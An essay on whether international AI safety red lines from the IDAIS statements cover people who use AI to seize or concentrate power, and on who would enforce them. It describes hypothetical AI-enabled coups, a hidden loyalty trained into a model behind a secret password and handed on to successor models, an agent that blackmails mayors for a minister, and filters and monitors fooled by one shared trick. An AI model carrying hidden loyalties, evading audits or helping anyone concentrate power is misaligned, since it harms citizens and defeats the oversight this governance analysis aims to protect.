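Chinese officials have used similar words for years. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), China told the United Nations in 2023 that humans should keep a "stop button", which clearly means that some human can halt the system. MIRI is an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding such signals. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humanity should always control AI, though "humanity" could mean any human being or people as a whole.

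In his keynote speech at the same conference on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain "under human control" and spoke of "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a think tank in Berlin, writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project, that this was his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. In January he had warned the Politburo about the dangers of future technologies in general. Like its English equivalent, the Chinese phrase does not specify who loses control.

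Arcesati doubts that Xi meant quite what AI safety researchers mean by "controllability" (可控, *kekong*). The term has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. She notes that Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks, which could reflect concern about faults in the models themselves. But she finds it unclear from the speech and other policy signals whether the leadership worries about misalignment as researchers abroad understand it.

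Her best evidence for a wider meaning is an essay published the day before the speech in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. She reads it as a sign that the party is leaning towards an idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement, subjectivity and power in the age of AI. That idea is closest to the third meaning, in which people keep the power to decide, and it goes further than any of the wording in the table. But a writer in a ruling party's journal can defend human judgement against machines without asking whether citizens can overrule the officials who direct those machines.

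In November *Qiushi* published an essay much closer to the Shanghai statement. It included warnings that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement by AI, could threaten human survival. The narrower idea has also reached the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state institute that employs two of the Shanghai signatories. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the academy lists "alignment resistance" among the risks of frontier models. Arcesati is probably right that official usage is wider than the researchers', but by late 2026 it also included their concern.

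In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives a practical explanation. She writes that officials thought regulating applications was enough while Chinese models lagged behind, but now that the models are near the frontier, China must engage with risks that worry other countries to lead credibly. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow. Knowing the motive would not show which kind of human control Xi had in mind.

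### When one person has complete control

Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control is therefore always relative to someone, and one group can have it while another has lost it. By this definition, people can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, for example when a court receives so much fake AI-generated evidence that the judges can no longer do their work.

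Under this definition, loss of control is so common that, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge, the potential for it has existed for a long time. A treaty that promised to prevent every such loss would be overpromising. The Shanghai definition is better suited to an emergency rule, because inspectors could at least agree on whether anyone can still shut a system down.

That advantage disappears when the system obeys one person perfectly. Suppose a president commands an AI system that assigns the country's police, screens its court cases and runs its tax office. The system follows all her orders, does nothing beyond them, and stops when she tells it to. Whether control means that some human can stop the system or that its principal can, nobody has lost control of it, even though the other citizens can no longer refuse, appeal or vote her out.

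An inspector using the Shanghai definition would have to report that the system was under control. The red line on deception would not apply either, because the regulators would work for the president and the system would have no reason to mislead them.

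## Whether the lines cover people who use AI to take power

Power concentration means that a person, company, party or state gains so much control over others that they can no longer check or reverse it. An example is a president who runs the police, the courts and the tax office through one obedient AI system. Power seeking, the subject of one of the Beijing red lines, means that an AI system tries to gain power for itself. An observer might see much the same events in both cases, such as a program gaining access to one ministry after another, but in the first case people end up deciding how to use that access, and in the second the AI system does.

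Gaining power over other people is ordinary and often harmless. A party that wins an election can raise everyone's taxes, but voters can remove it a few years later. A company may handle nearly all of a country's web searches, but a competition authority can still break it up. Power is concentrated, as the term is used here, only when the people who lose out cannot reverse it. Many of the ways to reverse it depend on people the powerful need, such as soldiers who might refuse an order, officials who might leak a document, or workers who might strike. AI could remove some of these checks by doing those people's jobs.

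AI misuse and power concentration overlap but are not the same. A gang that uses an obedient model to attack a hospital misuses it but gains no lasting control over anyone. A general who uses one to seize the capital both misuses it and concentrates power. Power can also gradually become concentrated in a few people's hands as thousands of offices replace staff with software, each for sensible reasons, and then it is hard to identify any misuse.

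### What the signatories wrote about power among people

The clearest passage on this question is a sentence in the Ditchley statement of October 2023, "Even aligned AI systems could destabilize or disempower existing institutions." It ends a list of dangers, after terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes human control. The next sentence begins "Taken together" and concludes that AI may pose an existential risk, so the signatories counted the harm that aligned systems might do to institutions as part of the danger to humanity. None of their proposals addresses that harm. They wanted independent auditors to examine developers' information security and the safety of their models, and an aligned model would presumably pass.

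The Chinese version, which CHAI published with the English, is milder. It warns that even AI systems "aligned with humanity" (与人类对齐) may damage or weaken existing "social mechanisms" (社会机制). Disempowering a court takes power from it and raises the question of who has that power now, while weakening a mechanism only makes it work less well. "Social mechanisms" is also vaguer than "institutions". It could include courts and parliaments, but might as easily suggest the job market or how rumours spread.

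The Ditchley translators could have used more exact words. Where the English text of the same statement calls for AI safety research "institutions", the Chinese has 机构, which means organisations. In the Venice translation, printed in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), "institutions" becomes 制度, an established system of rules. The Ditchley translators may have been cautious, or may only have wanted a smoother sentence. Tsinghua AIR, whose dean was one of the founders, gave Chinese readers the vaguer wording.

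Whether the sentence covers a coup depends on "aligned", which for the signatories includes fitting "appropriate norms and values" as well as the designer's intent. A system that helps its owner overthrow a government may fit the owner's intent, but few people would say that it fits appropriate norms. By the signatories' definition it is not aligned, so the sentence does not apply to it. The Chinese phrase "aligned with humanity" supports this reading. On this reading, the sentence describes a slower danger, in which many systems each do something that people reasonably want but together leave institutions with less power. The sentence could still cover a coup if "aligned" is read loosely, as the opposite of AI that escapes control.

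The word "existing" causes a different problem, because it applies to a military junta as well as a parliament. AI that helped a junta watch every citizen would strengthen the country's existing institutions. The sentence covers people who take power away from institutions, so it would miss this kind of use.

The Ditchley signatories also asked governments to "rein in reckless competition". The phrase follows one about "malicious or careless actors", so the worry seems to be that competitors will skip safety work, rather than that companies or countries are racing for dominance. If so, the request does little to prevent power concentration and may even encourage it, because letting a single company win would end the race, and a careful winner that answered to nobody would not count as malicious or careless.

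In Beijing the signatories wrote of governing artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) "safely and inclusively", through multilateral institutions that ensure "benefits are shared broadly". The text IDAIS published pairs this with measures to stop the most dangerous technologies from spreading. Multilateral institutions have states as members, so "inclusively" most naturally refers to which countries have a say. China's science minister, Yin Hejun, raised a similar issue in Shanghai in July 2025 when he named technological monopolies and "AI divides" as major challenges, according to Concordia AI. A government could have a seat in such an institution, receive its full share of the benefits and still use AI to make itself impossible to remove from power at home. Benefits can also be shared within a country without sharing power, for example if citizens get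 a monthly payment from the profits of AI but have no vote on who sets the payment.

The Venice statement comes closest to dealing with power inside companies. The signatories wanted a developer's safety case for a sufficiently advanced system to discuss "incentives and accountability structures" in order "to favor safety", but they did not specify to whom anyone should be accountable. The proposal could unintentionally help to limit abuses of power, because a board that can dismiss a chief executive for hiding test results might also dismiss one who wanted the company's models to serve him personally. The signatories also suggested that states give engineers "an individual duty to protect the public interest", like that of doctors and lawyers. This is more useful, because such a duty can outrank an employer's orders. An engineer told to make a model loyal to the chief executive would have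 a professional reason to refuse and perhaps a legal defence for doing so.

The Venice signatories also listed "reporting of the integration of AI in critical systems" among the measures for monitoring AI after release, which could help reveal slow changes in who holds power. A government that kept such reports could see how many of its own decisions it had handed to AI. But the signatories asked states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition", which deliberately sets aside the contest for power between states.

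The Beijing, Venice and London statements do not repeat the Ditchley warning about aligned systems. It is also missing from the organisers' account of Shanghai and from Concordia AI's, which found that much of the content echoed earlier statements. The organisers' web page, IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes the aim in Shanghai as keeping AI controllable and "aligned with human intentions and values". Beside the summary is a motto in Chinese about ensuring alignment and human control "to safeguard human welfare". Neither phrase covers cases where people's intentions conflict.

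The London signatories did write about who has dangerous abilities, but they worried that too many people would have them. They warned that abilities "previously concentrated in states" were becoming accessible to groups and individuals outside government, and they treated the earlier concentration as normal. Two smaller passages would limit the powerful. The signatories wanted companies to monitor their systems for misuse "with appropriate safeguards for user privacy". They also wanted governments to get early access to systems that could help with biological weapons, so that important judgements "are not left to developers alone", which would move power from companies to governments.

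A footnote defines the "non-state actors" the London signatories were worried about, but the English and Chinese versions printed by Tsinghua AIR differ. In English, they are lone individuals, criminal gangs and any other "non-governmental entities" willing and able to misuse AI. In Chinese, they are actors without a government's authorisation (未经政府授权的行为者), whether organised groups or individuals. The Chinese version better fits a colonel who turns his unit's hacking tools on the government that employs him, since he acts without authorisation but is hardly a non-governmental entity. The English version might cover a private company that breaks into opposition leaders' phones under contract to a ministry, while the Chinese version excludes it. Neither version covers a government that uses AI against its own people.

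### The argument that the lines stop short

Apart from the Ditchley sentence, the signatories wrote little about people who use AI to gain power. The red lines might still cover these people without naming them. The argument that the lines do not cover them has three premises.

1. The red lines limit what AI systems do or are able to do.
2. When someone concentrates power with AI, a person acts and the system obeys.
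3. Authorised conduct does not break a rule against unauthorised conduct.

If these are right, a person can use AI to take control of a country without any system crossing a line.

#### Rules for systems also bind their owners

The first premise describes the wording correctly, since every Beijing line is about what an "AI system" does or can do. But it supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because a limit on a tool also limits anyone who wants to use it. Although a ban on machine guns mentions only guns, it still stops a general from using them. The weapons and cyberattack lines apply no matter who owns the system, so a ruler who wants AI help with either needs a system that crosses a red line, even if that system is obedient.

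These two lines cover only some of the means of taking power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the non-profit Forethought, discusses how a small group could use AI to seize a state. The dangerous abilities it describes include weapons development and cyber offence, which the Beijing list partly covers, and strategic planning and persuasion, which the list does not cover. A ruler could use AI to plan arrests, write propaganda and command ordinary drones without crossing any line on the list.

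Some of those involved in the dialogues want red lines that bind people. Zeng and colleagues aim to prevent catastrophe by "constraining and regulating advanced AI and their related AI actors". This is good evidence that a red line can include people. It is weak evidence that the Beijing signatories meant theirs to, because Zeng and colleagues present their list as a replacement for the Beijing one.

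#### An obedient system can still be the one that acts

The second premise fits a general who steers each drone himself much better than one who gives an order and leaves the method to an agent. Suppose an interior minister tells an AI agent to make sure that his party wins the regional elections. The agent obtains log-ins to the voter register, reads forty mayors' private messages and uses what it learns to get each mayor to cooperate. The agent chose and carried out every step toward the minister's goal.

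The power-seeking line forbids a system to "unduly increase its power and influence", so it applies only if the agent itself gains power. If the agent moves money into the minister's bank account, the money is his and the line does not apply. But the log-ins are under the agent's own credentials, and the mayors are doing what the agent tells them. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and by that definition the agent has gained power, even though it will use that power only as the minister wishes. Similarly, in law, a trustee who holds a house for a child is its legal owner and can sell it, although the proceeds belong to the child.

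The objection to this reading is that an agent has no power of its own if it would give up every log-in when the minister told it to. The red line appears alongside rules on unapproved copying and on deceiving designers, which suggests that the signatories were thinking of systems that people no longer control. A regulator who tried to apply the red line to the minister's agent would probably lose the argument. Even if she won, she might achieve little, because the minister could have the agent hand each log-in to his staff as soon as it obtained one.

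Whether an AI system is obedient can also depend on who is judging. If an engineer secretly trains a ministry's AI system to serve him, the system obeys him and works against the ministry. To the ministry, it looks just like an AI system that gathers power nobody gave it, and the ministry may not find out for years that a person is behind it. When power shifts because thousands of employers replace staff with software, there may be no one who aims to take power, in which case the premise does not apply.

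#### Who is able to authorise

The third premise is true by definition, but it applies only to lines that make an exception for approval. The self-improvement line makes one with the words "without explicit human approval and assistance", and "unduly" in the power-seeking line may be another. The other three lines have no exception, so a model that can run a damaging cyberattack alone crosses the cyberattack line even if a president has approved it.

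Whether the two lines that allow for approval cover people who use AI to take power depends on whose approval counts. Suppose a colonel orders an AI-controlled drone unit to surround the parliament. The unit has its commander's approval, but he has no right to besiege a parliament. If approval has to come from someone with the right to give it, the unit is acting without approval. This seems a fair way to read "approval", and most armies already expect soldiers to distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones.

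The same reading is weaker against the president. She is the commander-in-chief, and if her allies in parliament have passed an emergency law, she may have the formal right to give the order. She also has no superior who could correct her. A rule against unauthorised conduct can cover a coup by subordinates, but it tends to fail when the people taking power are the ones who grant authorisation. The Chinese footnote to the London statement has the same gap. Closing it requires a standard outside the chain of command, such as a constitution, a court or an election, and the Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London signatories mention none of these.

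So the argument holds for the lines on self-improvement and power seeking, but not for the whole list. The lines on weapons and cyberattacks restrict people who want power as much as anyone else, and the line on deception can restrict them as long as there is still someone they could deceive.

### Five cases

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, they could have hidden loyalties, or a few people could have sole access to the strongest abilities. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process in which no one seizes power, but societies stop serving people because they no longer need them. Whether a red line covers a scenario does not depend on how likely the scenario is. The table's last column gives the smallest change to the Beijing text that would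 reverse the verdict, or settle it where it is uncertain.

| Case | Line engaged | Verdict | Change of wording that would alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader's AI security forces obey only him | Power seeking | Not crossed, as the forces gain nothing for themselves | "its own or anyone else's power" |
| An insider trains a hidden loyalty into a model | Deception | Crossed only if the loyalty affects the other four lines | Adding "or whose instructions it follows" |
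| A company keeps its best models to itself and approves their improvement | Self-improvement | Not crossed if the model still needs the company's approval or help | "approval from an authority outside the company" |
| A state owns an autonomous cyber weapon | Cyberattacks | Crossed once the weapon is able to cause serious damage alone | "without lawful authority", which would clear the state |
| AI slowly replaces the workers and officials on whom rulers depend | None | Not crossed | None, as long as the rule is about single systems |

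Davidson and his co-authors worry about loyal AI security forces because they would remove a weakness of ordinary dictators, who need other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 the KGB unit that was supposed to storm the Russian parliament did not do so, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within days. If seizing a capital takes 100 officers and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.6% (0.95 to the power of 100). If 100 copies of one AI system do the job instead, with the same 5% chance of refusing, they will probably all obey or all refuse because they have the same training, so the chance that all obey is close to 95%.

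The gap would be smaller in practice, because real officers watch one another and a coup can survive a few refusals. The leader also has an advantage that the percentages don't reflect, since he can test the system beforehand and learn what every unit will do, which no dictator can learn about an army. But because the units behave alike, they will all refuse unlawful orders if the developer has trained the system to do so.

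None of this crosses the Beijing lines as written. The leader gives the forces their weapons and positions, so they take no action to gain them, and he approves every additional copy. Ordinary drones and rifles are not weapons of mass destruction. One of the Venice proposals might cover the case indirectly. It suggests automatic checks that shut a system down when someone operates it outside the conditions its safety case assumed. If the safety case for a drone fleet assumed border patrols, a flight to the parliament building would trigger the shutdown. This would work only if the leader's government, which accepts the safety case, left that assumption unchanged.

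The hidden loyalty is the hardest of the five to judge. The deception line covers only misunderstandings about the other four lines, so whether it applies depends on what the model would do for the engineer. It applies if the model would copy itself to another server on his instruction or gather access for its own use, because the model is then more likely to cross a line than its designers think. It does not apply if the model would only tilt its advice in his favour and pass him confidential documents.

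Whether the line applies also depends on how many people know the secret. If only one of 400 engineers knows, the model plainly misleads "its designers". If the chief executive ordered the loyalty and the whole team knows, the line applies only if the model misleads regulators. If the regulators know too, the model misleads neither group and the line does not apply. The line is therefore less likely to apply as the plot gains support, which is the opposite of how a red line should work. The Venice idea of a public duty for engineers works better here, because each engineer who learns the secret gains a duty to act on it.

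Testing for a hidden loyalty is difficult even with honest inspectors. The engineer could make the model change its behaviour only when given a password of, say, twelve random lower-case letters. There are about 95 quadrillion such passwords (26 to the power of 12), and an inspector who tried a million every second for a year would get through roughly one in three thousand. Inspectors would have to look at the training data, the model's internal workings and the records of who changed what. The Venice signatories wanted independent auditors to have access to a developer's "staff, systems and records". Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are especially concerned about this route because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. A model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the next model, perhaps without the engineer doing anything further.

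The company that keeps its best models to itself doesn't need to hide anything. It uses its strongest model for research, sells a weaker one, and has its own managers approve each round of improvement, as the self-improvement line permits. Over time it may have abilities that no government or rival can match or even assess. The lines on weapons and cyberattacks still apply to a model that nobody outside has seen, since the Venice signatories wanted developers to prove the safety of systems they "develop or deploy". They were less clear about when developers must provide that proof. Their summary calls for a safety case before deployment, but it is debatable whether running a model only inside the company counts as deployment. Elsewhere they suggested that independent experts might have to approve the safety case before further training, which would cover the company's model but not how powerful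 the company had become.

The London signatories gave companies that keep powerful models to themselves a respectable reason for secrecy. They wanted developers to delay the release of models with dangerous hacking skills and to allow only verified users. Davidson and his co-authors, who are concerned about exclusive access, recommend sharing strong abilities with several independent parties. A company could meet both aims by choosing a few parties carefully, for example by giving the model to a parliament's auditors and a rival's security team without publishing it. But the two aims still push developers in opposite directions, and the London signatories discussed only delaying wider release.

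The Beijing line forbids the autonomous cyber weapon even though it belongs to a state. This is the only case in the table where the existing wording directly limits a government's power. The limit might also affect domestic politics, because a tool that can disable a foreign power grid can probably also break into the computers of an opposition party or a court. But the line does not cover human hackers who use AI, and a government can do much the same damage with them.

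The wording also looks easy to weaken. An exception for systems under lawful authority would exempt almost every state, and later lists by other groups have moved towards exceptions of that kind for weapons. A government that negotiated the red lines into a treaty would have an obvious interest in adding one. Unlike the other three rewordings in the table, which would make the list stricter, this exception would make it more acceptable to the states that have to adopt it.

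The last case is the one the Ditchley signatories described. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human work. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gives those people influence beyond their votes. Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike soon threatens most of its budget, so ministers negotiate. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work, and taxes on wages bring in 20% of revenue, with the rest coming from a few companies that run the AI. Workers have the same right to strike, but a strike now threatens only that 20%. If AI has also replaced police and tax officials, the government can keep operating during a strike.

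Kulveit and colleagues add that the parts of society affect one another. For example, companies that need few workers have money to spend on persuading voters, and a state that depends on those companies has less reason to stop them. People might lose influence everywhere without any AI system misbehaving.

A reasonable reply is that people without economic weight still have power today. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in many democracies fear them because they vote, so votes can protect people who have nothing else to bargain with. But the pensioners' influence depends partly on officials who count the votes, judges who settle disputes about them, and soldiers who decline to keep a defeated government in office. On this account, AI would also be doing that work. The main disagreement is whether laws and elections would hold up without those people, and the history of elections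 can't settle it because no state has yet run without human officials.

An inspector could not detect this process by examining any single system. The AI that processes pension claims might be accurate, obedient and cheaper than the clerks it replaced, and the same could be true of every other system in the government. The Beijing lines apply to one system at a time, so rewording them would not help. A useful rule would apply to institutions, for instance by requiring that a human official with the power to say no decide every appeal. The Venice proposal for reports on AI in critical systems would at least supply the figures.

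### Rewording the power-seeking line

Stricter versions of the power-seeking line could cover several of these cases, but each has a drawback. The simplest would forbid systems to "unduly increase" their own or anyone else's power. It covers the leader's security forces and the minister's election agent. It could also cover software that helps a candidate write better speeches, or a sales agent that wins customers from a rival, because much useful software is meant to increase someone's power. The rule would rely on the word "unduly", which is still undefined, to distinguish a coup from an election campaign.

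Replacing "unduly" with "unlawfully" would give the inspector laws to check against. The colonel's siege of parliament, the hidden loyalty and the blackmail of the mayors are unlawful almost everywhere. But the new wording would not cover a ruler who changes the law first. If the president's allies pass the emergency law, a system that then enforces it complies with the red line.

An emergency law would not exempt an action from Zeng and colleagues' rule against actions aimed at masses of people without their consent, because such a law does not amount to the population's agreement. The rule would cover the security forces if they acted against the population at large, though perhaps not if they arrested thirty judges. It also allows an exception for actions that society has approved, which a ruler who controls the vote count could claim by holding a referendum.

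A rule could instead name the checks on power that must be preserved. For example, it could say that no AI system should help anyone remove the means by which others can replace, overrule or refuse them. Like the existing red lines, this limits the conduct of AI systems, so it would fit the form of the Beijing list. It would apply whether the person giving the orders is a colonel, a chief executive or a president, and whether or not the law has changed. Its weakness is that it relies on the judgement of the system or its developer. Suppose floods have destroyed a third of a country's polling stations three weeks before an election, and a minister asks an AI system to draft a bill postponing the vote by two months. The bill would temporarily remove the voters' means of replacing the government, and an honest minister would ask for the same bill as a dishonest one. Refusing could leave a third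 of the country unable to vote, but a system that agrees, and agrees again when the minister wants another two months, may have helped to end elections.

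## Who would enforce the lines, and what power that would give them

A rule against removing checks on power would leave much of the judgement to an AI system or its developer. The IDAIS signatories wanted outsiders, including regulators, independent auditors and eventually an international body, to judge compliance with the Beijing red lines. Anyone able to stop a model that is about to cross a line could also stop one that is not, so these outsiders would gain power over the people who build and use AI.

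### One model, from registration to export

The signatories made their proposals in several statements and never combined them into one procedure. Suppose Brazil has adopted all the proposals, and a Brazilian company wants to train a model called Heron and sell it abroad.

The company first registers the training run. In IDAIS's Beijing text, registration covers models and training runs above a set level of computing power or ability, so that a government can see the most advanced AI on its territory and stop a dangerous model from spreading. The threshold might be 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and Heron needs three times that. The signatories of the Ditchley text (IDAIS, 2023) also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, which would let the regulator notice an unregistered run.

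The company also has to predict how Heron will behave in outside tests, which is another Ditchley proposal. Suppose it predicts that Heron will solve 20% of a set of hacking puzzles, and Heron solves 45%. The size of the error matters as well as the score, because it gives the regulator reason to doubt the company's other beliefs about Heron.

Heron's score is above the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Under IDAIS's Venice proposals, independent auditors inspect the company's staff, systems and records. The company also has to write a safety case, which outside experts may have to approve before training continues.

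The signatories wanted safety cases to be quantitative. Heron's might give a 1 in 10 chance that the model can carry out a damaging attack alone, a 1 in 50 chance that an attacker gets past its filters in a given year, and a 1 in 20 chance that the company's monitoring misses the attack. If these are independent, the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05). But if the filters and the monitoring use the same software to recognise malicious requests, a trick that fools one also fools the other, and the risk is 1 in 500. Each of the three figures might still be correct, so auditors could discover the shared software only by looking inside the company's systems.

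The published versions differ on who judges a safety case. The IDAIS text requires it to convince "the scientific community", which makes scientists the judges, including the signatories' own colleagues. The version that Noema printed requires it to show a low probability of harm in a transparent and explainable way, but doesn't specify who decides how low the probability must be.

After Heron goes on sale, automatic tests continue, and the company reports incidents to a central database. The Venice signatories also wanted states to agree on tripwires, which are conditions that trigger a response without further debate. One tripwire might be Heron completing a simulated attack on a power grid. The regulator would then follow an existing plan for who cuts off access and which governments to warn.

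The Beijing signatories wanted to open global markets only to countries whose regulations meet a common standard, as judged by an international audit. The audit would examine Brazil's rules rather than Heron, so the company would depend on its own government to be able to sell Heron in Japan. If Brazil failed, careful and reckless Brazilian developers alike would lose their foreign customers, which would give exporters a reason to press for better rules. If Brazil passed, Japan could accept the Brazilian auditors' work without repeating it, an arrangement the Venice signatories called mutual recognition.

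If Brazil declares that Heron was its only training run of that size this year, other states may still doubt it. The Venice signatories hoped that states could eventually check such a declaration with audit trails, which are software records of what ran and when, and with mechanisms built into AI chips. The check must not give away the model. Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data, but concedes that the tools and rules for verification are far from settled. Proof that one run took place also does not rule out a second run on undeclared chips, which a suspicious rival would worry about most.

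The Venice signatories described an international body that would begin as a meeting place for national safety authorities. It could later set standards and penalise states that ignore them, for example by closing markets to those states.

### A third of the research budget

At Ditchley and again in Beijing, the signatories asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund it in the same proportion. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026), revenue from frontier models grew by over 400% in a year. If research budgets grew as fast, spending a third of them on safety would require more than five times as much money a year later, and there might not be enough trained people to hire with it.

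The request has a loophole because each developer decides what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably prevents some accidents but also improves the product. In Venice the signatories proposed separate global funds for independent research, which would make it harder for developers to count product work as safety research. In the IDAIS text these funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research, while Noema's version sets the target at a third. The signatories may have softened the figure, or Noema may have printed an earlier draft.

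### The London statement

The London signatories turned from the models themselves to the people who might misuse them, arguing that AI lowers the skill needed to do harm and raises the amount of harm one attacker can do. They forecast that people outside government would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities by spring 2027. According to the text Tsinghua AIR published, frontier systems could already finish in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The signatories thought some damage was likely because preparation had lagged, but that urgent work could prevent society-wide damage.

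In July, Paris Peace Forum (2026) reported that criminals and state-linked groups were trying to use closed and open-weight models to carry out attacks from start to finish. This fits the forecast but does not confirm it, because attempts can fail and the forecast was not about state-linked groups.

The signatories expected biology to follow the same pattern more slowly. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. In controlled studies, the systems gave people substantially more help with virology protocols than the internet alone. The evidence about actual laboratory work is weaker, because as of mid-2025 the systems could help non-experts with only some of the steps. Models trained on genomes had already generated new, viable organisms, and the signatories feared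 AI might soon help people design pathogens more dangerous than any in nature.

| | Against cyberattacks | Against biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Leading AI countries build their own capacity to test models | The same, with early access for authorities to the riskiest systems |
| **Release** | Agreed levels of ability trigger tests and delays, under a legal compact | Dangerous abilities and datasets only for validated users until defences mature |
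| **Access** | Validated defenders first, then identity checks for the strongest models | Identity checks, training models to refuse, monitoring of use |
| **Open-weight models** | Delay matters most here, because release is irreversible | Hazardous material filtered out before training |
| **Wider defences** | Stronger infrastructure, modernised software, shared warnings of attacks | Mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, better detection and response |

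A model never learns the hazardous biology that its developer filters out of the training data, whereas anyone with the weights can train away some other safeguards. The signatories thought filtering could slow the spread of dangerous abilities but would not last as the only defence, because a capable group could train the model on the missing material. They therefore also wanted governments to secure the most worrying pathogen datasets.

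Anthropic announced on 7 April that it was restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. The meeting began ten days later. The signatories' plan to give validated defenders access first closely resembles what the company had just done on its own. They wanted governments to support such schemes, and they wanted a legal compact to set the rules for testing and delay.

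#### Bad intent or no permit

The English and Chinese London footnotes define "non-state actors" differently, which would lead to different vetting schemes. The English definition depends on intent to misuse AI, so a developer using it would look for signs that a customer meant harm, whereas the Chinese definition depends on a government's authorisation, so the developer would check for a permit.

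Suppose a retired engineer tests the security of her town's water system as a hobby and reports what she finds. The Chinese definition covers her because she has no permit, though she falls outside the English one because she has no bad intent. Elsewhere in both versions, the signatories call the actors they fear "malicious", which should protect her if regulators read the whole text. If they copied only the Chinese footnote into a law, she would lose access.

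### How enforcement could concentrate power

These measures would let governments and a few companies decide who may build and use the most powerful AI. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out, citing occupational licensing as one example. The cost of proving that a model is safe could have the same effect. If Heron's registration, audits and safety case cost $20 million, they would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion project and 40% to that of a $50 million one. The signatories' thresholds would spare small models most of this cost, but a small company would face it just as it began to compete with the leaders.

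Large developers also know more than the people who check them. Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised expert discussions in which participants noted that advanced abilities are mostly in private hands, while under-resourced public institutions are responsible for oversight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article points out that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, and treats their part in shaping the rules as essential from the start. That may be unavoidable, but it could also lead regulators to adopt the companies' own idea of what a dangerous model is.

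Dong applies the argument to rivalry between countries. Dong argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have also served as tools of industrial policy, because they shield chosen firms, control access to markets and make export controls look respectable. Dong's example is Mythos, an American product. Dong says that mostly American institutions wrote the standards for it, and that access followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. Dong gives no figures for the claim about access, and a developer might simply give access first to organisations it already knows. The worry is more serious for the Beijing proposal on markets, under which whoever writes the standard could shut out a competitor's whole country.

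Open-weight models are a partial remedy for this dependence. A newspaper that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer or the government decides, while a customer of a closed model can lose access overnight. The Ditchley plan to register open-source copies would weaken that independence. Center for Data Innovation (2024) published a statement asking governments, universities and laboratories not to restrict research on the safety of open-source AI. The London proposals could satisfy this modest request, since their signatories wanted more research on safeguards for open-weight models. The broader claim that people need open models as protection against those who control closed ones conflicts with delayed release.

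If the London measures worked as planned, they would also widen the gap between what governments and their citizens can do with AI, because governments would keep abilities that private people lost. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* describes how states use AI in cyberattacks, with examples from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It concludes that international efforts will have limited impact as long as the main AI cyber powers won't accept meaningful limits.

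### Replies

The main reply is that uncontrolled spread would be worse, because nobody can recall a published model. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, compares two models from 2025. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, judged that Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, whose weights are public, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. The Centre admits that those benchmarks do not measure the same thing as Anthropic's risk tests, but one company's caution protects people much less if another company publishes a similar model.

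Licensing seems to have an advantage over release because a parliament can repeal a licensing law that turns out to be too strict, but only if it can still overrule the government that issues the licences. A ruler who used control over AI to make himself impossible to remove would not repeal the law that helped him. Either licensing or release could therefore be a permanent mistake, and the choice depends on which mistake is more likely. Licensing is safer in a country with independent courts and a free press than in one without them.

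The Centre itself proposes a middle course in which developers may publish weights once they have shown that release is safe enough. This would affect few models. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, and even among the ten most downloaded, some are about 400 times larger than others. The Centre also takes the benefits of openness seriously, citing an estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's economy. However, it has little evidence on open-weight models specifically.

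Some of the Venice proposals address the concern about capture. Independent auditors would prevent developers from assessing their own work, as long as the developers do not choose and pay the auditors. The signatories left open whether they would. The signatories also wanted many governments and philanthropists to fund research on verification, so that no single country could shape the tools used to check the others. However, they also invited corporations to support the funds, which weakens that protection.

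Mutual recognition would prevent one country from becoming everyone's gatekeeper. But if Japan has to accept Brazil's approval, for example, developers can seek approval from the most lenient regulator among the countries that recognise one another. The international body could prevent this by setting a minimum standard, but it would then become the gatekeeper itself.

### Limits on the enforcers

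The table covers the Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London texts.

| Who gains power | What they could decide | Limits in the texts | What the texts leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Which models may run, and who may use the most dangerous abilities | International audit of national rules, and other states' checks on safety claims | Appeal to a court, published reasons for refusals |
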